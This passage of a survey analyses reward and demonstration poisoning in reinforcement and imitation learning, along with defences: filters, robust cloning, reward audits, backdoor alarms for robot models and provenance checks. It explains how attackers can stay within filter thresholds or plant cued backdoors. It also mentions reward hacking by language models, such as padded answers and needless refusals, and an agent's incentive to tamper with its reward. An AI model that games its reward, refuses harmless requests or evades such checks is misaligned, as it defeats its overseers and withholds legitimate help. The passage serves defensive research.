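An attacker who can change rewards without limit can sustain bad behaviour indefinitely. An attack is more interesting if it needs less change to the rewards as the learner adopts the behaviour. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) call an environment attackable if an attacker can make the learner follow the attacker's chosen policy in nearly every episode while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

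They consider linear environments, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, and give an exact test for whether such an environment is attackable. The attacker looks for false reward weights that leave the rewards for his preferred actions unchanged but make each of those actions better than every alternative, by some margin, in every state his policy visits. With such weights, he has to alter rewards only when the learner deviates, which happens less and less often. The environment is attackable if and only if the largest possible margin is positive, and a standard solver can compute that margin.

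The test can fail even in a simple case. Suppose a robot chooses between speeds of 1, 2 and 3, and its learning method assumes that reward is a constant plus a weight times speed. An attacker who wants the robot to choose speed 1 can make the weight negative. An attacker who wants speed 2 cannot succeed, because the reward for speed 2 is always halfway between the other two and can never be the highest. The robot is safe from the second attacker only because its reward function is too simple to favour speed 2, so it also could not learn that speed 2 was best if that were true.

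Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues checked the test on three simulated control tasks. They first trained a network to find features that made each task approximately linear, then attacked 100 versions for each verdict the test could give, for up to 20,000 episodes. The table shows how often the learner's final behaviour matched the test's prediction.

| Task | Attackable by the test: attack reached its goal | Robust by the test: attack failed |
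|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah (a running robot) | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The predictions are good, though attacks succeeded against 7 to 12 per cent of the supposedly robust versions. Repeated training runs produced different features for the same task, and the robustness result changed with them, so robustness in these tests depends on the features as much as on the task. The paper's conclusion claims success at predicting attacks in the original environments. The evidence better supports an earlier passage, which cautions that no guarantee may hold there.

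### Demonstrations, comparisons and numbers

The table compares what an attacker can do with one item of each kind of feedback.

| | Demonstration | Comparison | Numerical reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one corrupted item can express | A choice in every state along a route | A preference between two outcomes | The value of one step, by any amount the system accepts |
| Limits from the environment | The route has to be physically possible | None on the label | None on the number, but the learner has to take the step |
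| How it looks to an inspector | Bad behaviour shows on replay | Like an ordinary disagreement | Large changes stand out, small ones look like noise |
| Where the error ends up | In a learned reward, or in a cloned policy | In a reward model, or in the policy under DPO | Usually in value estimates and the policy |

Most of these entries follow from how the methods work. None of the studies gave one attacker the same task and budget with each kind of feedback, and comparing their results can't replace such a test because the attacks differed in other ways. Alipanah's attacker wanted a low return, Baumgärtner and colleagues' wanted favourable mentions of a brand, and Zhang and colleagues' wanted one particular policy and could alter every reward the learner received. The sizes of the attacks, such as one per cent of the comparisons, a tenth of the demonstrations or a change of 0.2 per step,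 also have no common unit.

One false comparison label can change a learned reward much less than one false numerical reward can. If 100 recorded rewards for an action are all 1 and an attacker adds one of −1,000, the average falls to about −8.9. If 90 of 100 labels favor answer A over answer B and the attacker flips one of those 90, the gap between the learned rewards falls only from 2.20 to 2.09. Studies of reward poisoning therefore have to cap the change to each reward, whereas a comparison label can only switch from one answer to the other. An attacker who writes the answers as well as the label can do more with each comparison. Suppose A cites one more source than B, and the reward is a weight times the number of sources. An attacker who submits pairs that differ by four sources, and always marks the answer with fewer sources as better, can reduce the weight to zero with 20 comparisons,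 instead of the 80 needed when the pairs differ by one source.

Alipanah's attacker can plan only possible routes, whereas Nika and colleagues assume that theirs can find a pair with whatever difference in features it wants. Their assumption is a reasonable approximation for text, because anyone can type any answer, but it is doubtful for comparisons of robot recordings, which someone has to produce first.

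In the *Best-of-Venom* experiments, clean reward models disagreed with more than a quarter of the honest labels, so a false label is hard to tell from an unusual opinion. The paper also reports that its rewritten answers were very similar to the originals in wording and meaning. By contrast, the falls in the earlier cliff example would be obvious on replay. However, none of these studies tested real inspectors on either task.

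A corrupted reward model can do further damage whenever a developer uses it to train another language model, just as a corrupted IRL reward can when a robot uses it at a new site. The extent of the damage depends on how hard the next learner searches for behaviour that earns high reward. Best-of-N can only select from answers that the language model already writes. If a clean model mentions Coca-Cola favourably once in 10,000 answers, a batch of 32 has only about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing such an answer for the poisoned reward model to favour. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore expect an attack on the reward model alone to work mainly for subjects that the language model already mentions often. The delivery robot that learned to value flower beds is not limited in this way, because it plans its own route to them.

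## Detecting, outvoting and auditing bad demonstrations

A designer can look for false demonstrations before learning, limit their influence during learning, or check the result afterwards. Each defence relies on something she already trusts, such as an honest majority or a set of clean recordings. An attacker who can corrupt or imitate what she trusts can defeat the defence.

### Filtering before learning

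Alipanah tested whether a neural network could separate false trajectories from genuine ones without being told which were which. The network compresses each trajectory into a list of 64 or 128 numbers, called an embedding. A second network reconstructs the demonstrator's actions from the embedding and the states. Similar trajectories should get similar embeddings, so the false ones might form their own cluster.

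In Four Rooms, the expert's trajectories formed a distinct cluster, and the attacker's trajectories lay further from it when the similarity budget ε was larger. In CliffWorld, the two groups overlapped, and the expert's trajectories split into several small clusters with false trajectories nearby. Alipanah presents these results only as plots, with no detection or false-alarm rates.

Some of the contrast may come from the choice of attacks. The plotted budgets ran from 5 to 300 in Four Rooms and from 0.1 to 100 in CliffWorld. If the features count the moves spent in each kind of cell, two trajectories can be at most about 71 apart in Four Rooms and 14 apart in CliffWorld. The smallest budget was therefore 7 per cent of the maximum distance in Four Rooms but only 0.7 per cent in CliffWorld, which makes the closest imitations in CliffWorld much harder to spot.

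The plots also colour each point by its true source, which a real designer would not know. She could keep the largest cluster and discard the rest. That would probably work in Four Rooms if most of the data were genuine, but in CliffWorld it would discard many of the expert's trajectories.

An attacker who knows a filter's threshold can stay just within it. Suppose each contributor records 20 trips through the six-cell grid, and honest people go through the puddle on a tenth of their trips. If the designer rejects anyone with more than five puddle trips, she loses about 1 per cent of the honest contributors, but an attacker can submit five and pass. If attackers supply a tenth of the data, this weakens the puddle weight from −2.2 to −2.0. Without the filter, they could weaken it to −1.45.

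Longer records allow a stricter filter. If each contributor records 100 trips, the share of puddle trips varies less among honest contributors, and a limit of 17 puddle trips also rejects about 1 per cent of them. The strongest attack that passes now weakens the weight only to −2.1. A stricter filter also lowers the loss bound for feature matching. If the filter limits how far the attacker's average features can lie from the expert's, halving that limit halves the largest possible loss.

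Filters work badly where there is no honest data for comparison. In the flower-bed example, all ten trips from the side gate are the attackers'. A filter that removes unusual trips would remove these, but it would also remove the first honest trips from the side gate, which the designer needs most.

### Outvoting the bad data

Robust statistics leaves the bad data in and uses an estimate that a minority of the data cannot move far. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to behavioural cloning in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*. Ordinary cloning picks the policy π with the lowest average of −log π(a | s), a penalty that grows as the policy gives the demonstrated action a lower probability. A few absurd actions can have penalties large enough to dominate the average.

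The median-of-means method shuffles the data into blocks, averages the penalty within each block and takes the median of those averages. If more than half the blocks contain no false data, the median cannot fall outside the range of the clean blocks, however extreme the others are. In the full version, the learner also compares its policy with a rival policy, π′, and solves

min over π, max over π′: median over blocks j of [ℓ_j(π) − ℓ_j(π′)]

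where ℓ_j(π) is the average penalty in block j. It is looking for a policy that no rival can beat by much in the median block.

To keep most blocks clean, the designer needs small blocks. Suppose 100 of 1,000 demonstrations are false. In the worst case, each lands in a different block, and together they spoil 100 blocks. The designer then needs more than 200 blocks for a clean majority, which means fewer than five demonstrations per block. The table also shows the average outcome when she shuffles the demonstrations at random.

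| Demonstrations per block | Number of blocks | Spoiled blocks, worst case | Spoiled blocks, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 333 | 30% | 27% |
| 4 | 250 | 40% | 34% |
| 5 | 200 | 50% | 41% |
| 10 | 100 | 100% | 65% |

Liu and colleagues prove their guarantee under a stricter condition than this majority argument requires. Each block can hold at most 1/(3δ) items, where δ is the share of false data and an item is a single state and action. The limit is three items when 10 per cent of the data is false and one when 20 per cent is. They state the guarantee for any δ below one half, but above one third the limit is less than one item, so no block size can satisfy it.

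Within these limits, the learned policy stays close to the expert's in the states that the expert visits. Part of the remaining error shrinks as the designer collects more data, but the part that depends on the share of false data does not. The bound on lost return can be too loose to be useful. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a policy can lose at most 10, but if the unstated constant in the bound is 1, the bound is about 32 at 10 per cent contamination.

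Liu and colleagues trained policies for four simulated walking and running robots on 60,000 recorded actions, and corrupted up to 20 per cent of them. Their method scored nearly as well as the expert at every level of corruption, while ordinary behavioural cloning did far worse as corruption increased. At 15 per cent corruption, ordinary cloning fell short of the expert even with 80,000 actions. However, the false actions were either random or set at random to the highest or lowest possible value, so they favoured no particular wrong behaviour and were an easier test than coordinated false actions would be.

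### Why the guarantee does not extend to a reward

Maximum entropy IRL begins by averaging the features of the demonstrations, and a designer could replace that average with a median of block averages. In the six-cell grid, this fails even if everyone is honest. With three trips per block and a tenth of trips going through the puddle, 73 per cent of blocks contain no puddle trips. The median is therefore zero instead of 0.1, and the fitted puddle weight falls without limit. Larger blocks would give a better median, but each attacker could then spoil more honest data.

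Medians also discard information about rare situations. The ten trips from the side gate fall in at most ten blocks. In every other block, two policies that differ only at the side gate have the same penalty, so the median difference between them is zero. This removes the influence of the attackers' preference for flower beds, but it would also remove the influence of ten honest demonstrators at the side gate.

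Alternatively, the designer could clone the demonstrations robustly and then fit a reward to the clone's behaviour. In the original environment, a learner that matches the clone's average features earns the same return as the clone, so the guarantee on return still holds. The guarantee does not extend to the reward itself, because the theorem covers only the policy's actions in states the expert visits, and many rewards that agree on those actions lead to different behaviour in a new environment.

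Alipanah leaves robust IRL to future work and suggests optimising for the worst case, giving unusual trajectories less weight, or combining rewards learned from different subsets of the data.

### Salvaging parts of demonstrations

An attacker may alter only part of a demonstration, so discarding all of it wastes the rest. *Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) proposes cutting each demonstration into two or three parts of equal length and comparing each part with demonstrations known to be clean. The comparison measures how much their states and actions overlap and the Fréchet distance between their paths, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other without either turning back. A classifier uses both measures to accept or reject each part. The learner then clones a separate policy for each stage of the task and switches between these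 policies as the task proceeds.

Dasgupta tested this on LunarLander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The attacker altered 30, 60 or 90 per cent of 1,000 demonstrations, and 30, 60 or 90 per cent of the actions in each altered demonstration. The classifier correctly classified 75 per cent of whole trajectories, 69 per cent of halves and 71 per cent of thirds. It accepted fewer than 10 per cent of the altered ones.

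Most of the classifier's mistakes were therefore rejections of good material. For halves, Dasgupta also reports an F1 score of 0.82. F1 usually combines the share of rejections that were correct with the share of bad halves that the classifier caught. If Dasgupta uses it this way, the score and an accuracy of 69 per cent can both be right only if the classifier also rejected nearly all the good halves.

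The table gives median game scores for some of the tests with two parts.

| Part of recording altered | Demonstrations altered | Actions altered in each | Parts kept | Score before repair | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 60% | 30% | First half | 144 | 277 |
| End | 60% | 60% | First half | −17 | 270 |
| End | 90% | 90% | None | −528 | 269 |
| Beginning | 90% | 90% | None | −549 | 269 |

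The clean recordings account for nearly all of the improvement in the repaired scores. Dasgupta reports 27 such tests. In nine, the attacker altered only 30 per cent of the demonstrations, and the agent already scored above 265 without repair. In 12 others, the method rejected both halves, and the agent always scored exactly 268.76, apparently what it achieves from clean recordings alone. In the remaining six, the method kept one half and the agent averaged about 270, so the salvaged halves added less than two points.

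The method also uses the true reward, which a designer using IRL does not have. Dasgupta uses it to label the classifier's training examples and to overrule a rejection when a part earns almost as much as a clean one. Without the overruling, the method discarded at least half of the usable material when 30 per cent of the demonstrations were altered, but the agent's reward changed by only 1 to 3 per cent. People would still need another way to label the training examples.

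### Reading the learned reward

A test from the main gate does not expose the delivery robot's fault, but the robot's learned reward has only two weights, and anyone who reads them can see that the flower-bed weight is +4.2. A cloned policy has no reward weights to read, so the designer would have to think of testing it at the side gate to find the same fault.

With a more complicated reward, the designer can use a planner to search for faults. She simulates a site with many flower beds, has the planner find the route with the highest learned reward, and checks where it goes. The simulation has to include flower beds, but she doesn't have to guess which situation will trigger the bad behaviour, as she would with a cloned policy. If the reward is a neural network, the search may also turn up inputs that no robot will ever encounter.

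Reward ambiguity makes individual reward values unreliable. Potential-based shaping can make an honest reward look bad, as in the puddle example, or a bad reward look good. If each flower bed has a potential of −8, entering one contributes 4.2 − 8 = −3.8, which looks like a penalty. The robot gets the 8 back when it leaves, so it still gains 4.2 per bed. An auditor can avoid both mistakes by comparing complete routes with the same start and finish, since shaping adds the same total to each when γ = 1.

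Comparing routes cannot reveal a preference that the demonstrations didn't show. When the only data are honest demonstrations from the main gate, the weight on flower beds stays at zero because nobody showed a preference about them, though the zero could be mistaken for indifference.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, apply this kind of audit to language models trained on human preferences. They are looking for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its reward, not for poisoning. They assume that training has made each answer y to a question x more or less likely according to its reward. The reward is then the score that DPO uses, plus a constant c(x) for each question:

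R(x, y) = β log(π_trained(y | x) / π_original(y | x)) + c(x)

where β is the penalty strength, as before. To estimate R, they train a network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set that also contains four answers by the original model. A second network breaks the resulting score into contributions from many separate features. Features that contribute unusually strongly to known examples of hacking become suspects.

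To check the reconstruction, Beigi and colleagues trained models on five known reward functions and tried to recover each one. The rank correlation between the true and recovered scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, where 1 means the same order. They claim in their introduction that it was at least 0.89 in every case, but their results contradict this. They then trained new models on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 chose the new models' answers over the original models' answers 46 to 49 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected if the two were equally good.

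Beigi and colleagues tested detection on three kinds of hacking, including padded answers and needless refusals. Their detector gave a randomly chosen hacked answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one 86 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 58 to 79 per cent for hand-written rules. They do not report a false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, so it is unclear how many good answers a working detector would flag. When they retrained a model with a penalty on the suspect features, it refused 8.2 per cent of harmless requests instead of 23.4 per cent, and still refused about nine in ten harmful ones.

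Because R scores a whole answer at once, shaping between steps is not a problem. The formula still does not determine the constant for each question, the overall scale, or the score of any answer that neither model writes. The last gap matters most for poisoning, because if the questions never contain a backdoor's cue, the trained model never gives the planted answer and the recovered reward contains no sign of it. The method also needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the fault, so somebody has to know what fault to look for.

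### Alarms while the robot is running

A designer who cannot find a backdoor in advance can try to detect it when it activates. *TMT* (2026) describes a detector for vision-language-action models that monitors the model's internal activity. The detector learns what normal activity looks like from trusted runs without the cue. One check measures whether the model's representation of its inputs resembles the representations in those runs. Another predicts how the representation should change from one layer of the network to the next and measures the error. Either check can trigger an alert.

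The table shows how often the detector raised an alarm in simulation. For the columns on new tasks, the detector was trained on three tasks and tested on seven others.

| Attack | Effect of the cue | New tasks: caught | New tasks: false alarms | Familiar tasks: caught | Familiar tasks: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | The task fails | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 1.6% |
| GoBA | The robot pursues the attacker's goal | 83.4% | 8.6% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
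| DropVLA | The gripper opens | 73.6% | 0% | 100% | 1.3% |

GoBA is hard to detect because the robot still reaches and grasps normally, but for the wrong purpose. Of the ten other detectors compared, the one that caught the most triggered runs on new tasks caught 43 per cent of them, but it raised false alarms at the same rate. Even the new detector's false-alarm rate could be a problem in practice. If the cue appears in one run in 1,000, then 100,000 runs on new tasks would produce about 83 genuine alarms and 8,600 false ones.

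The results on new tasks also depend on the detector having already caught the backdoor on a familiar task, because it chooses which layers to monitor only after that. Without the layer check, it caught only 15.2 per cent of DropVLA runs on new tasks. A backdoor that first activates during an unfamiliar task might therefore escape detection more often than the table shows.

On a real robot arm, the detector caught every GoBA run on two new tasks and raised no false alarms, with 30 runs per task. The true false-alarm rate could still be about 5 per cent, given only 60 runs without a false alarm.

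Once a developer knows the cue, she can try to remove the backdoor. *TMT* uses a frozen copy of the poisoned model as a teacher. A second copy is trained on each scene with and without the cue, to do in both cases what the teacher does without it. This raised success at the proper task from less than 1 per cent to between 92 and 96 per cent when the cue was present, and changed it by at most 2.2 percentage points when the cue was absent. The repair assumes that the model behaves well without the cue. If the policy did harm all the time, the second copy would learn to do the same, and the detector would learn from the policy's ordinary runs to treat the harm as normal.

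### Knowing who supplied the demonstrations

Dasgupta and *TMT* both start from recordings that somebody already trusts, but neither tests how a developer should decide which recordings to trust. A developer can keep provenance records of who supplied each demonstration and who has changed it since, and can restrict who may add or edit data.

Provenance records make the other checks more useful. The designer can refit the reward without each contributor's data in turn and see which weights change. If all ten side-gate trips came from one account, removing that account takes the flower-bed weight from 4.2 to zero, which shows that the weight depends entirely on one contributor. If the trips came from ten accounts, removing any one of the nine that crossed the flower bed lowers the weight only to 4.1. The check therefore works only if attackers cannot easily open many accounts. One defence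 against poisoned comparisons uses separate data for the reward model and the language model, and it also depends on knowing whether the same people contributed to both.

None of these studies measures how well such controls work for demonstrations. The controls would not stop a trusted contributor who lies or someone using a stolen account.

### Which attackers each defence covers

The table matches each defence to the attackers it can stop, assuming that the designer has what the defence requires.

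| Defence | What the designer needs | Who it can stop | Who can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Honest examples of the same situations | A saboteur whose demonstrations look unusual | One who stays within the threshold |
| Median-of-means cloning | A clean majority of small blocks | A minority with extreme false actions | One who supplies most of the data |
| Salvaging parts | Clean recordings of the whole task | Someone who alters sections of recordings | One who corrupts the clean recordings |
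| Reward audit | Readable features, or known examples of the fault | Someone who plants a general preference | One whose cue never appears in the audit |
| Run-time alarm | Trusted runs and access to the model's internals | Someone who plants a backdoor with a cue | One whose damage needs no cue |
| Provenance and access control | Reliable identities | An outsider, or one person with many accounts | A trusted contributor who lies |

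A strategic demonstrator may get past all six methods because she uses her own name, completes the task, and only exaggerates how she would like it done. Ben's hour of vacuuming with no time in the kitchen is a plausible demonstration from someone who dislikes kitchens, so an auditor who found that the learned reward gave the kitchen a low weight would have no reason to think it wrong. Methods that limit what people can gain by exaggerating suit this problem better than methods that look for bad data.

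These defences also do not remove an agent's own incentive to tamper with its reward, so that problem still needs a remedy such as the counterfactual one.
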